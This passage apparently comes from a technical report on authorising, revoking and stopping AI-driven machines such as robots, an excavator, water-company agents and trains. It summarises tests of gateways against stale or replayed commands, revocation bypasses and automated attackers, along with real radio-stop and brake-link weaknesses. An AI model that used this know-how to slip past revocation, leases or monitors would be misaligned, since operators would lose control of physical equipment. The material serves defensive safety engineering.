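where δ is the delay between the failed check and the brakes, and v and b are the speed and braking rate, as before. At 1.2 metres per second, a robot that checks every five minutes can cover 360 metres before it finds out. In most warehouses it would simply finish its errand. If it checks every 10 milliseconds, it covers 12 millimetres. Either way, braking adds the 0.45 metres from Or's example.

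Checking more often therefore helps only up to a point. The distance covered between checks equals the braking distance when the check interval P is v/2b, which is 0.375 seconds for this robot. Shortening the interval from 10 milliseconds to 1 reduces the total stopping distance of about 46 centimetres by only 11 millimetres, while halving the speed cuts the braking distance from 45 centimetres to 11.

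The check also has to use current information. If a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second checks its permission every 10 milliseconds against a list it downloads every five minutes, it can still travel 360 metres after the permission is withdrawn.

### How queued commands lose their authority

Stopping a robot achieves little if old commands can start it again. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *NavGPT-3*, address this in a navigation system where a language model plans the route and a smaller, faster model steers by predicting eight waypoints at a time. At most one operation at a time holds motion authority, which is the permission to issue movement commands. The system also keeps a version number, a counter that goes up whenever the system revokes or replaces that permission. Each command carries the number under which it was issued. A filter on the robot passes command u from operation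 o at time t only if

G(o, t) = 1, version(u) = g(t) and the preconditions of u hold

where G(o, t) is 1 while operation o holds the permission to move, and g(t) is the current version number.

Suppose the number is 7 when the robot's laser scanner detects an obstacle. A monitor revokes the permission without waiting for the language model, and the number becomes 8. The waypoints still in the queue carry the number 7, as does any command from a calculation that began before the alarm, so the filter rejects them all. Clearing the alarm does not make them valid again. The robot needs fresh observations and a new permission before it can move again.

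A simple on/off switch would not give this protection. Once somebody switched the permission back on, the filter would accept the old waypoints again, even if they led through the obstacle.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with 30 trials for each version of the software. In one set of trials, they delayed the model's replies and resent outdated commands. A basic version, which had a planner and its tools but no overlapping review or priority for alarms, accepted outdated commands in 11 trials, compared with one for the full system. In another set, an obstacle entered a protected area around the moving robot. The basic version missed 9 of 30 stops, and the full system missed none. The time within which 95 per cent of stops were completed was 2,150 milliseconds for the basic version and 180 milliseconds for the full system.

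Much of the improvement came from letting the monitor revoke the permission immediately. When an otherwise identical system handled alarms at the next regular control step, the 95 per cent figure was 1,310 milliseconds.

The rule as written should block every outdated command, but one got through, and a safety case would have to explain why. Thirty trials are also too few to show that missed stops are rare.

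### Where to make the last check

In many plants, the component that checks a command works from a copy of the machine's state. D'Agati and colleagues measured the effect of relying on that copy. In their main experiment, an emulated controller held the true state of a production line, and a central store held a slightly delayed copy. They sent restart commands and timed an operator's pause to reach the controller up to 200 milliseconds after each one. In some trials, the operator also resumed the line shortly after pausing it.

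| Last check before the restart | Restarted a paused line | Restarted after a pause and resume |
|---|---|---|
| In the central store, on the copy | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| In the controller, on the current state | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| In the controller, on a version number | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The failure rate of about half depends on when the researchers injected the pauses, so it does not predict how often such failures would occur in a factory. The zeros in the first column follow from the design, because the controller checks the state in the same 10-millisecond cycle that produces the effect. A faster check on the copy would reduce the gap but not eliminate it.

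The last column concerns the same weakness as the on/off switch. If an operator pauses the line, opens a guard, clears the jam and resumes, a controller that checks only the current state detects a running line and accepts the old restart command. A version number shows that the state changed in between. The plant's rules determine whether the command should still run, but the controller cannot apply a rule against it without a record of that change.

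Version numbers have a cost, which is that they can cancel valid commands. If changes that advance the number arrive at random at a rate λ, and a time Δ passes between the two readings of the number, the chance of wrongly cancelling a valid command is

1 − e^(−λΔ)

If changes occur at random, averaging 100 a second, there is a 39 per cent chance of at least one between two readings taken 5 milliseconds apart. In the experiments, when every sensor update advanced a single counter for the whole cell, the system cancelled 12 per cent of valid commands at 20 updates a second and 64 per cent at 100. It cancelled none when the counter advanced only for changes relevant to the command.

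"Relevant" needs a careful definition when the command depends on a continuous signal. D'Agati and colleagues replayed a recording from a hydraulic test rig against commands that required the pressure to stay below a threshold. The pressure never crossed the threshold, but it changed slightly in almost every reading. Counting every change as relevant cancelled 37 per cent of the commands, while counting only changes in whether the condition was met cancelled none.

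A gate that uses both approvals and version numbers can still allow an action when no live approval covers the machine's current state. Suppose approval 3 covers a valve in state 7. The valve moves to state 8, and a supervisor issues approval 4 for that state and then withdraws it. If the gate checks separately for a live approval and for an approval that names the current state, approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to require a single approval to pass every check.

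D'Agati and colleagues also tested a stop that arrives while a restart is waiting for its last check. Without extra protection, the restart went ahead after the stop in 238 of 330 trials. They then added a fence, which records the time of the stop and makes the system refuse any earlier command for the same machine. This reduced the number to zero. The stop itself skips these checks, because somebody wanted the machine stopped even if the command looks out of date. The fence covers one machine and one copy of the checking software, so a plant with several copies would need to coordinate them.

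These methods close the gap only for information that the controller holds. The line's pause state is in the controller, but a manager's decision to withdraw an agent's permission may be stored on a server in another building. Santos-Grueiro suggests that the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the receiving system uses up as it performs the action. If the receiving system does not check with the approval service again, a withdrawal may come too late to stop that one action, but only until the reservation expires.

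The experiments used software controllers whose "effect" was a change in memory, with no moving conveyor. They also covered only the start of an action. Once a long movement has begun, the machine needs a way to detect that permission has been withdrawn and to stop safely.

### An excavator and a closed site

Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, using a simulated 30-tonne excavator that takes its plans from a language model. The excavator digs, swings round with a full bucket and dumps the soil at an approved site. An operator may close the site at any time, including while the bucket is on its way there.

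When the gateway approves a movement, it issues a lease that works once and covers:

- the action, including its destination and speed
- the exact path that the machine's four joints will follow
- the position of the joints at the time of approval, and how far they may drift before the movement starts
- the version of the operator's mission
- the capability that grants the permission, and the lease's own expiry time

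A code calculated with the gateway's secret key protects all these items from tampering. Tying the lease to an exact path prevents an attacker from substituting a different one. In one test, an attacker used the approval for one dumping site to request a movement to another site that the mission also allowed, and gateways without this binding let it through.

Just before the movement starts, the gateway checks that the lease is genuine, unexpired and unused, that the action and path match it, and that the operator's permission still stands. It also compares the joints with their approved starting position. It then marks the lease as used and releases the movement. Throughout, it holds two locks that prevent anyone from changing the mission or revoking the permission. A revocation therefore either takes effect before the release and blocks the movement, or takes effect afterwards, when a monitor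 has to detect it.

The allowance for drift matters because a loaded machine never stays perfectly still. In the digging tests, the joints moved before all 52 delayed starts, by up to 0.0033 radians (about a fifth of a degree), so a gateway that required an exact match would have refused every one. The lease allowed about 0.1 radians, which the researchers derived from how close the planned path comes to the limits of the joints and cylinders.

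The first set of tests covered only commands, with no digging. It had 552 attack cases in 23 families and 120 benign cases in five families. Forty-eight of the attacks could not produce an unauthorised start under any gateway, which leaves 504 that could.

| Gateway | Unauthorised starts |
|---|---|
| No checks | 504 |
| Physical checks only | 504 |
| Mission limits and physical checks | 240 |
| Full checks at approval, few at the start | 120 |
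| Full method | 0 |

The physical checks stopped none of the 504 attacks, because the attacks used movements that the machine was able to perform. The gateway that let 120 attacks through made all the correct checks at approval, but when the movement started it verified only that the token was genuine, unexpired and unused. The attacks that got past it revoked the permission after approval, replaced the mission or target, or changed the machine's state. The full method also accepted all 120 benign cases. A variant that required an exact match in position was just as secure but refused 24 of the benign cases.

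The team also ran automated attackers that saw the gateway's decisions and adjusted their next attempt. None of their 5,120 attempts succeeded against the full method. Like the zeros in the conveyor experiment, this result mostly confirms that the software follows its design. The 120 failures are more informative because they come from a gateway that many engineers might consider adequate.

For the loaded tests, the team varied the soil and digging depth across four cases and closed the site at ten moments after the movement started. With a gateway that checked everything at the start but did not monitor the movement, the excavator carried on and dumped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil, a full load, in the closed site. With a monitor that rechecked the permission every 10 milliseconds, no soil reached the site if the operator closed it before dumping began, about 11 seconds into the movement.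 If the operator closed it during dumping, at most 0.33 cubic metres landed there.

Several hundred kilograms of soil still fell. Some of it was already in the air when the monitor detected the closure, and withdrawing permission could not stop it. If people might be standing where the soil lands, the safety case needs a physical barrier or a check that the area is clear before the bucket tips.

### Choosing how to stop

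The simplest way to stop the excavator is to freeze its target position, so the controller tries to hold every joint where it is. The study compared this with a planned stop that slows each joint smoothly and, if the bucket has tipped too far, curls it back to keep the soil in.

The planned stop follows a fifth-degree polynomial in time. Its six coefficients allow it to match the joint's position, speed and acceleration at the start and to reach a specified position with zero speed and acceleration at the end. The software tries durations from 0.5 to 8 seconds in steps of 0.05 seconds and takes the first that passes its checks on joint limits, acceleration and hydraulic flow.

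| | Freeze the target | Planned stop |
|---|---|---|
| Most soil in the closed site | 0.24 m³ | 0.33 m³ |
| Time to settle while swinging | 6.3 s | 2.1 s |
| Swing back after stopping | 24.9° | 0.05° |
| Peak torque on the swing drive | 102% of nominal limit | 74% |

Freezing spilled less because the bucket stopped tipping almost at once. But the upper part of the excavator was still turning, with more than a tonne of soil at the end of its arm. The swing drive stayed at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds, and the machine overshot and swung back by as much as 25 degrees. On a real site, that return swing could hit someone who thought the excavator had stopped.

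The curl-back accounts for part of the planned stop's performance. In the dumping tests, the same smooth stop without the curl-back let up to 0.51 cubic metres reach the site.

During a planned stop, the machine may keep turning through as much as 33 degrees before it comes to rest, a disadvantage the table leaves out. If the bucket is 8 metres from the pivot (an assumed figure), it could travel about 4.6 metres along an arc in that time. A safety case for people near the excavator would have to show that this arc is kept clear, as well as the approved path. Freezing did better during dumping and the planned stop did better during swinging, so a machine might use a different stop for each phase, but that combination would need its own tests.

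All these results come from simulation, with a model of how soil breaks, slides and falls. The simulation also paused the excavator while the software computed the stop, which took a median of 142 milliseconds of real time. A real excavator would keep moving. If t is the moment of revocation, the stop begins no later than

t + Δ + δ

where Δ is the interval between checks and δ is the time needed to compute and install the stop. With Δ at 10 milliseconds and δ at the median, that is 152 milliseconds, nearly all of it computation. Half of the computations took longer than the median, so a safety case would need a worst-case figure, or a stop that the machine computes in advance and keeps ready. The machine would also have moved on from the position where the planned stop was meant to begin.

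The guarantees also assume an honest operator, correct sensors and clocks, and no route to the hydraulics that bypasses the gateway. The loaded tests used scripted proposals rather than a language model's, so that every gateway received the same ones. The team tested two small language models separately, on commands alone.

### Why revoking one token may not be enough

The excavator has one gateway and one movement to stop, but an agent that has worked for hours may have started tasks in several systems. Suppose an agent at the water company is flushing the mains overnight. It submits a job to the pumping station's scheduler to open valve 3 at 02:00, and it gives a sub-agent a token to monitor the pressure. At midnight the duty operator revokes the agent's token, and the agent's program exits. The valve still opens at 02:00, because the scheduler had already accepted the job and runs it with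 the station's own credentials.

Requiring every delegated token to expire no later than its parent would limit the sub-agent but not the scheduler, which no longer needs a token. Cancelling the agent's run may not help either. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none reliably blocked actions after a pause, cancellation or timeout.

*When Does Authorization End?* (2026) distinguishes three possible effects of revocation. It may prevent new uses of a permission, such as a scheduler creating further jobs. It may prevent a use already under way from having an unauthorised effect, so that a job scheduled for 02:00 cannot open a valve. Or it may do both for everything derived from the original permission. An operator who presses "revoke" probably expects the third, but revoking a token may only prevent new uses.

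Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a procedure for the complete version. It starts from the root, the original grant from which all the agent's permissions derive, and has four steps:

1. A central ledger retires the root's current epoch, which works like a version number. Nobody can issue or widen a permission under that epoch any more.
2. Every system that can carry out a protected action installs a fence. From then on it refuses any action that relies on the retired epoch, including jobs it accepted earlier but has not yet committed to.
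3. Each system reports what it had already committed to before its fence went up, and the coordinator matches every message that one system sent with its receipt or rejection by another.
4. A checker returns one of three verdicts: quiescent (the old permission can cause no new protected action), not quiescent, or indeterminate.

Matching messages is necessary because two systems can each correctly report that they have no work left while a message is still travelling between them. If an answer is missing, the verdict is "indeterminate", however long the coordinator waits. At the water company, a contractor's online scheduler that cannot report its pending jobs would prevent a clean verdict.

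Revoking everything the agent touched could also do harm. The pressure monitor may also serve the south district under a separate grant from another operator. Zhu and Wang let such work continue only if it switches explicitly to the other grant, which must be current and sufficient on its own. Otherwise the sub-agent could keep using the revoked permission while appearing to rely on the valid one.

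The procedure was tested in 17 small scenarios on one computer, and all ended as predicted. Cancelling the task alone did not stop an action already on its way in either of two trials. Retiring the epoch without installing a fence also failed to stop it in the one trial run. When the epoch was retired and a fence was installed, the receiving system refused the action in both trials. The trials are very few, but they support the argument that the system performing the action has to enforce the revocation. The tests involved no real cloud services or industrial equipment.

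The procedure also doesn't confirm that physical movement has stopped. Zhu and Wang use "quiescent" to mean that no new action can start under the old permission, but an action that a system committed to before its fence may still run to completion. If the station had started opening valve 3 just before its fence went up, the water company could receive a clean verdict while the valve was still moving. A technician who needs to work on that valve still has to check its position and lock out its power.

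## When refusing a command creates the hazard

A gate fails closed if it refuses every command it cannot verify. A machine fails safe if a fault leaves it in a safe state. A database that fails closed usually also fails safe, because it does nothing when it refuses a query. But a machine whose gate refuses a command keeps doing whatever it was doing, which may be what the command was meant to stop.

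Here "fail closed" refers only to the gate. Plant engineers also use the term for a valve that shuts when it loses power or air pressure, though a cooling-water valve often has to open instead.

Write a₀ for what the machine does if no new command gets through. In the notation used earlier, refusing a command in state s is safe only if

S(s, a₀) = 1

A gate accepts an action a only if a is authorised and S(s, a) = 1. This rule does not cover a₀, so a gate can follow it and still cause an accident. If a and a₀ are both unsafe, the machine needs a third action worked out in advance.

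### An aircraft, a reactor and a tunnel

The figures in these three examples are invented. An uncrewed cargo aircraft is 60 metres above the runway and descending at 3.5 metres per second. A controller notices a truck on the runway and sends the command to go around. The controller's certificate expired at midnight, so the gate refuses the command. Here a₀ is the landing that the gate accepted some minutes ago. The aircraft will touch down in about 17 seconds, which is probably too little time for anyone to renew the certificate.

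A chemical reactor allows more time, but less than it first appears. The temperature T of the liquid rises at a rate of

dT/dt = (q_r − q_c)/mc

where q_r is the heat the reaction gives off, q_c the heat the cooling water removes, m the mass of liquid and c its specific heat. Take 1,000 kilograms of liquid with a specific heat of 2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. If the reaction gives off 150 kilowatts and the cooling removes 100, the temperature rises by 1.5 degrees a minute. An agent asks to open the cooling valve further, but the gate cannot reach the server that confirms permissions, and refuses. If the reactor can stand another 15 degrees, there seem to be ten minutes left. But many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 degrees. If this one does and the cooling stays at 100 kilowatts, the operators have about four minutes.

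If the same server is unreachable, the same gate should block a command to add more reactant. Whether a missing credential should block a command therefore depends partly on what the command does, and a single rule for the whole reactor will be wrong for one of the two valves.

A lease, which is a permission that expires unless renewed, can stop a vehicle in a dangerous place. A driverless bus travelling at 15 metres per second takes 133 seconds to pass through a two-kilometre road tunnel with no signal. If it renews a 60-second lease at the entrance, the lease runs out 900 metres in. A bus that stops there blocks the lane, and if a lorry behind it is on fire, the passengers are left sitting in the smoke. A 150-second lease would get the bus out, but anyone who withdrew the permission just after it entered could not stop it until it reached the far end.

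Ideally, the permission itself would state what happens when it lapses. The bus could slow down, keep to its lane and stop in the first lay-by after the exit. The excavator in the earlier experiments similarly had a planned stop because freezing its joints made it swing.

### Why emergency stops usually ask for no credential

The person who first notices that a machine is about to hurt someone may be a cleaner, a visitor or a technician with a login for a different machine. Even someone with the right login needs perhaps five seconds to type a PIN, and the warehouse robot described earlier covers six metres in that time.

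A false stop also tends to cost much less than a missed one. Suppose a credential would prevent f false stops a year, each costing c, but would block or delay too long a fraction q of the g genuine ones, each at a cost of H. The credential is worth having only if

f × c > g × q × H

In a workshop with 12 genuine emergency stops a year, a login that spoiled 1 in 50 of them, at a cost of 500,000 euros each, would cause an expected loss of 120,000 euros a year. If it also prevented ten prank or accidental stops a year that cost 2,000 euros each, it would save only 20,000 euros. These numbers are invented, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion that a red emergency stop button on a wall should not require a login.

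The button is also protected because a prankster has to walk up to it, possibly in front of witnesses. Physical presence is a weak credential that takes no time to check. A stop signal sent by radio lacks this protection. One sender can halt many machines, repeatedly, without being seen, so f and c both rise. But q can fall, because a radio can sign its messages with a built-in key without any extra step by the user.

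### False stops on Polish railways

Poland's radio-stop signal triggers trains' emergency brakes remotely, and in 2023 it required no credential. Unauthorised signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions over the last weekend of August that year, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). More signals stopped 25 passenger trains on Tuesday 29 August, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

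By then, police had arrested two men accused of sending the signal three times on the Sunday morning. One was a serving police officer. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) adds that the Russian national anthem had reportedly played over staff radios, but that, according to a leading cybersecurity website, the incidents were most likely a prank.

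The 25 trains were delayed by an average of seven minutes on the Tuesday, or just under three hours in total. The network's operator, PKP PLK, said passengers were in no danger because radio-stop is separate from the equipment that controls rail traffic. The operator has an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible because the signal can only brake trains. Preventing one collision through proper use of radio-stop would justify many seven-minute delays.

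A safety case would also have to cover the hazards of stopping. Some of those trains might have halted in a tunnel or on a bridge, and passengers on a stationary train may climb down onto the track. Frequent false alarms also give managers a reason to switch the system off. The abuse predates 2023. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes a state audit of disruption from unauthorised radio-stop signals going back to 2020.

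Hackaday's *Polish Railways Fall Victim To Cheap Radio Attack* (2023) draws a comparison with the emergency brake inside a carriage, which only someone on board can pull. It also reports that Poland planned to move to a more secure digital radio system by 2025 and keep the old one for shunting and a few other uses. Better authentication would protect against forged signals, but not against jamming if the trains also brake whenever they lose contact, because an attacker needs no key to jam the signal.

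### Old keys in Taiwan

On 5 April 2026 a false general alarm on the internal radio of Taiwan's high-speed railway stopped four trains and disrupted the network for 48 minutes. The radio system had cryptographic keys, but nobody had changed them for 19 years, according to The Next Web's *A student with a laptop and a radio stopped four high-speed trains*. Police identified a 23-year-old student as the sender.

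Officials at first suspected an employee, because only station staff used such radios. CPO Magazine reports that staff followed the emergency procedure and told the trains to brake, and only later counted their radios and found none missing. That was the right order, because counting the radios first would have delayed the emergency stop. Police then took about two weeks to find the sender, using radio logs and camera footage.

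The railway had accepted the risk that a genuine alarm would fail if the radio's key failed, but had let the credentials' protection against alarms from outsiders weaken. A safety case that claims only staff can raise an alarm needs a deadline for replacing the keys.

### The brake link on American freight trains

The last wagon of a long American freight train carries an end-of-train device, which SecurityWeek says replaced the caboose, the crew's wagon at the rear. The device sends data to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes on command. This saves time in an emergency. The ordinary brake signal is a change of air pressure in a pipe along the train. It travels no faster than sound, so it takes at least six seconds to reach the end of a two-kilometre train.

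In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, disclosed that the radio link has weak authentication in all versions of its protocol (CVE-2025-1727). The link can detect a garbled message but cannot establish who sent it. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), an attacker could make a train stop suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. CISA classes the flaw as not remotely exploitable, so an attacker would have to be within radio range. As of September 2025, nobody had reported an attack to the agency.

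The possibility of brake failure separates this case from the Polish one. The argument for leaving stop signals open assumes that the worst a stranger can do is stop the machine. CISA warns that false commands could overwhelm the brakes, so a channel intended for emergency braking could also disable them. An assessor who sees the words "emergency link" should ask which commands the link accepts and what happens when someone sends each one repeatedly.

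A credential seems justified here, mainly because the driver would not depend on it. If the radio link rejected a genuine command because of a faulty key, the air pipe would still apply the brakes, though those at the rear would respond several seconds later. However, owners cannot simply add a credential. Siemens, one of three manufacturers with affected devices, says the flaw lies in the protocol and no software fix is planned. The Association of American Railroads is pursuing replacement equipment and protocols.

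### Letting urgent commands through

A designer has several ways to avoid both an open radio channel and an authorisation gate that blocks cooling water, and most machines will need more than one.

AuthGuard-R, the hospital robot's authorisation system, fails closed for ordinary mission actions, so it refuses them if the mission has expired, a reading is stale or the policy checker crashes. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that this reduces availability when the gate, the clock or the network is down. They therefore separate mission progress from emergency safety and authorise a small set of emergency actions in advance, under a separate policy. Their examples are stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help.

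Each action also needs narrow conditions on the robot's state. For example, releasing a gripper is right if it has closed on someone's hand but wrong if it is holding a heavy load over someone's foot. Returning to a safe position has the same hazards as any other movement. The conditions should also rely on trusted sensors, because false emergencies are one of the attacks the system has to resist. Chepuri and Srivastava cite work showing that an attacker can keep a robot stopped with false but plausible warnings.

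The paper also warns against having the controller carry out the language model's raw command when the gate crashes, because every crash would then give the agent full permission. The emergency actions therefore have to run in a component that still works without the gate. The paper describes this arrangement but does not test it, so a safety case could borrow the design but would have to supply its own evidence.

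Local physical controls are the oldest remedy and probably still the best where people are present. A stop button, a pull cord or a handwheel on a valve works without a clock, network or account. It must act downstream of the authorisation gate, because a button that only sends a request to the gate fails when the gate does. Local controls do little for an unmanned pumping station or a robot at the far end of a field, where help may be an hour away. They also offer only the actions built into them, so a stop button is no use to an aircraft in flight.

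An emergency override account lets a person do what the gate would otherwise refuse. Hospitals and IT departments call this "breaking the glass". The credential might be a smart card in a sealed box in the control room. Using the card sounds an alarm and leaves a record that a supervisor reviews the next day. Unlike a fixed list of actions, an override account can deal with situations that nobody foresaw.

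The emergency override card is also the most dangerous credential on the site. As the shared-credential calculation showed, one login that defeats several protections can dominate the total risk. The override should therefore bypass the authorisation gate but not the relief valve or the speed limiter. Review works only while overrides are rare. If operators use the card every week because the normal login is slow, misuse will look like every other entry in the log. Someone also has to test the card, because one that has gone unused for three years may have expired.

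Cached permissions deal with the loss of a network. The machine keeps its last valid permission and may continue to use it for a set time T after contact ends. If outages last m minutes on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, the share that outlast the cache is

e^(−T/m)

If outages average 10 minutes, a 30-minute cache covers 95 per cent of them and a one-hour cache covers 99.75 per cent. However, a permission withdrawn during an outage keeps working until the cache expires, so a thief with a stolen permission has a reason to cut the connection. A designer can limit this risk by caching only part of the permission. During an outage, the reservoir agent might keep the right to hold the water level steady but lose the right to change the target level.

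### What IEC 62443-3-3 says

*Industrial communication networks* (IEC, 2013), Part 3-3 of the main international standard for the security of industrial control systems, states in its introduction that security measures should not be able to disable essential services or functions, including emergency procedures. It adds that ordinary IT security measures, as organisations often deploy them, can do this.

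The standard uses "should" here, and the wording is in its introduction rather than in a numbered requirement. But it returns to the subject in a clause headed "Support of essential functions", which is among the system-wide constraints that come before the detailed requirements. The detailed requirements cover certificates, unsuccessful logins, session locks and the ending of remote sessions, and any of these controls could shut out an operator at a bad moment. Some of the requirements allow exceptions where compliance would violate a fundamental operational requirement, and the owner may then need a compensating measure.

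The introduction leaves the owner to identify which functions are truly essential, which is the hardest part. It suggests that engineering support might not be essential in some facilities, and that a temporary loss of such a function may be acceptable. For the reactor, the cooling valve would be essential but the recipe editor would not. If one AI agent operates both through one account, the owner has to classify commands, because classifying accounts no longer separates essential functions from the rest.

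The 2013 edition was still current in June 2025, according to *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from the industry alliance ISAGCA. A European draft amendment to Part 4-2, which covers individual components, would change that part's own clause on essential functions, according to the contents list of ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026). In the US, CISA's guidance *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) similarly rejects the blanket use of IT-style access checks in plants.

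### How a legitimate operator loses control

Operators can lose access to a plant without an attack if its certificates expire. Expiry dates are set years earlier, and machines commissioned in the same week with the same settings have certificates that expire in the same week. Short-lived certificates avoid a forgotten deadline but need frequent renewal. A site with 200 devices and monthly certificates needs 2,400 renewals a year, and if 1 in 1,000 fails, two or three devices a year will stop accepting commands.

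The gate can treat an expired certificate differently from a forged one, because a certificate that expired yesterday identifies its holder about as well as it did the day before. The gate could accept emergency commands signed with an expired certificate, raise an alarm and refuse all other commands. It should refuse even emergency commands signed with a revoked certificate. It can be hard to tell whether an expired certificate had also been revoked, because certificate authorities often remove certificates from their revocation lists once they expire.

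Clock faults are harder to notice. In the signing scheme for the pumping station, commands expire after five seconds and the gate allows for a two-second difference between clocks. If the gate's clock falls more than two seconds behind, the gate rejects every new command as dated in the future. If the clock runs more than seven seconds ahead, the gate rejects every command as expired. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by 20 parts per million, or about 1.7 seconds a day. A gate that loses its time server could therefore start rejecting valid commands after little more than a day if its clock is slow, or after about four days if it is fast. The operator would see only that the station had stopped responding, even though the password, key and network were all working.

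Account lockout is meant to stop people guessing passwords, but it also lets them shut out the real user by repeatedly entering wrong ones. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a security research group, describes attackers who lock accounts, delete them or change their credentials to keep legitimate users out. When an intruder locked staff out of the controllers at the Polish heat and power plant described earlier, the staff regained access through a factory reset. Without a reset function, the controllers' protection against strangers would have kept the staff locked out.

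A fire or a power cut can create an emergency and take down the authorisation server at the same time, so the server's average availability can understate the risk that it will be unreachable in an emergency. A server that is available 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about nine hours a year, which would affect only one emergency in a thousand if emergencies happened at random moments.

Central services can also fail over a wide area. On 17 March 2022 electronic traffic control systems failed across much of the Polish rail network, putting 19 control centres out of operation. Zubrzycka-Wasil reports that 1,328 trains ran late, often by more than two hours, and that the railways withdrew another 457. Zubrzycka-Wasil does not attribute the failure to access control, but a permission server for a national fleet would be just as central. Most trains can wait at a platform during an outage,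 an option the reactor and the aircraft lack.

There are far fewer accounts of machines becoming uncontrollable because of an expired certificate or an ordinary lockout than the mechanisms would suggest. In the nearest documented case, software locks stopped about 30 Polish passenger trains from running after a company other than the manufacturer had serviced them, although the trains were in full working order. The service company hired hackers, who found that the control software immobilised a train if it had spent more than ten days at coordinates matching the workshops of the manufacturer's competitors. Another locking condition depended on the distance travelled.

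Zubrzycka-Wasil presents deliberate sabotage by the manufacturer as a suspicion, and the Polish audit office has not investigated it. Whatever the motive, the operator was entitled to run the trains, but no credential it held could make them move. Trains that cannot leave a workshop endanger nobody, but a lock that depends on distance could in principle take effect while a train is in service. A machine's safety case should therefore list every condition that can take control away from the operator, including those set by the supplier. An operator can test for some of them by moving a spare machine's clock past the expiry date, disconnecting its server and locking its accounts, then checking which commands still work.

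### Which commands a missing credential should block

The table gives a default answer for each kind of command. A credential also counts as "missing" if it has expired or the gate cannot check it, but not if somebody has revoked it. The physical limits apply in every row, and a particular machine may need a different answer if its hazard analysis supports one. If the only way to supply a credential is to wait for someone at a remote desk, the analysis should include that delay.

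| Command | Should a missing credential block it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, from a control on or beside the machine | No | The stop itself must be safe, as with a planned stop for a swinging load. |
| Stop one machine, over a network | No, if it can safely stand still | Log the sender's address and investigate repeated stops. |
| Stop many machines, by radio | Yes | Each machine also has a local stop, and the radio signs without help from its user. |
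| Move towards a safe state, such as opening the cooling valve or going around | No, if the action is on a short list approved in advance | A trusted sensor, or a person at a local control, confirms the emergency. |
| Continue a task already under way | Not at once | A cached permission covers a fixed time, then the machine goes to its planned safe state. |
| Free a trapped person | No | Use a local mechanical release that cannot restart the machine. |
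| Start, or restart after a stop | Yes | The machine can safely stay stopped while someone obtains a credential. |
| Go faster, push harder or add reactant | Yes | Keeping the present setting must be safe. |
| Override the gate in an unforeseen emergency | Yes, but the credential must work offline | Staff test it regularly, and a supervisor reviews every use. |
| Switch off an independent safety function | Yes, even in an emergency | The override account does not cover it. |
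| Change the program or the safety limits | Yes | The old program keeps running, or the machine is already in a safe state. |

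## Human approval and remote operators

The authorisation gate holds some commands until a person approves them, and it handles that approval like any other authorisation step. The safety argument assumes that these approvals are sound. But the approver may lack information, make a mistake, answer late or stop paying attention, so a safety case has to include an argument that the approver is reliable, as it would for a sensor.

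### Advising, approving, driving and taking over

The word "operator" covers several jobs with different risks. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares how seven US companies with self-driving vehicles use remote staff. The office wants safety benchmarks for this work, so it is not neutral, but most of its facts come from the companies' letters.

A person who advises a vehicle responds to its requests for help or suggests a way round a problem, but the vehicle controls its own movements. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) similarly describes advice that the car may use or reject.

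Approval is narrower, because the person only accepts or refuses what the machine proposes. At May Mobility, remote staff can approve driving choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, according to the company's letter to Markey. The vehicle can still reject, adjust or delay the approved choice if road conditions require it.

In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes over a network. Tesla told Markey that its staff can do this at up to 10 miles per hour, or about 4.5 metres per second. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. If that delay occurs in each direction, a car at Tesla's limit travels 2.7 metres while the picture reaches the driver and the command comes back, not counting the driver's reaction time. Tesla gave Markey no figures for its delay.

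Taking over means taking command from the machine, for example by grabbing the steering wheel or switching a valve to manual. One company's staff may both advise the machine and take over from it. Waymo says its remote staff do not drive, but its US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A safety case that covers only advice would omit the team's ability to move the vehicle.

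### Settling who is in command

Factories use hardware to determine who or what can command a machine. A mode selector is a switch, often with a key, that sets which kind of control is active. On a robot it might offer automatic running or slow manual movement, and on a pump it might offer local, off or remote. The teach pendant has an enabling switch that stops the arm if the worker lets go. Single point of control means that while one station has command, no other station can start a movement. With all three in place, a scheduling program cannot start a robot arm while a worker is teaching it, but these controls do not show that the worker is looking at the arm.

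A remotely driven machine needs equivalent controls. The machine can record who is in command and reject movement commands from anyone else, as the navigation system with version numbers did. In place of the enabling switch, the driver's console can send a continuous signal while the driver holds a control. If the car tolerates half-second gaps in that signal, it travels another 2.2 metres at Tesla's speed limit before it starts to brake. Engineers may want to allow longer gaps on a poor connection, where the extra distance is most likely to matter.

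A handover can go wrong by leaving two parties in command, or none. The machine should therefore keep command until the person has seen its current state and accepted. If it cannot carry on and nobody accepts, it should go to its planned safe state. The manual control's setting also has to match the machine's. Suppose an agent is holding a valve at 40 per cent while the manual dial is still set to 90. Switching to manual would make the valve jump by 50 percentage points, which could cause a pressure surge of the sort the reservoir policy's rate limit was meant to prevent. Control engineers call a changeover without such a jump "bumpless transfer".

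### The case for asking a person

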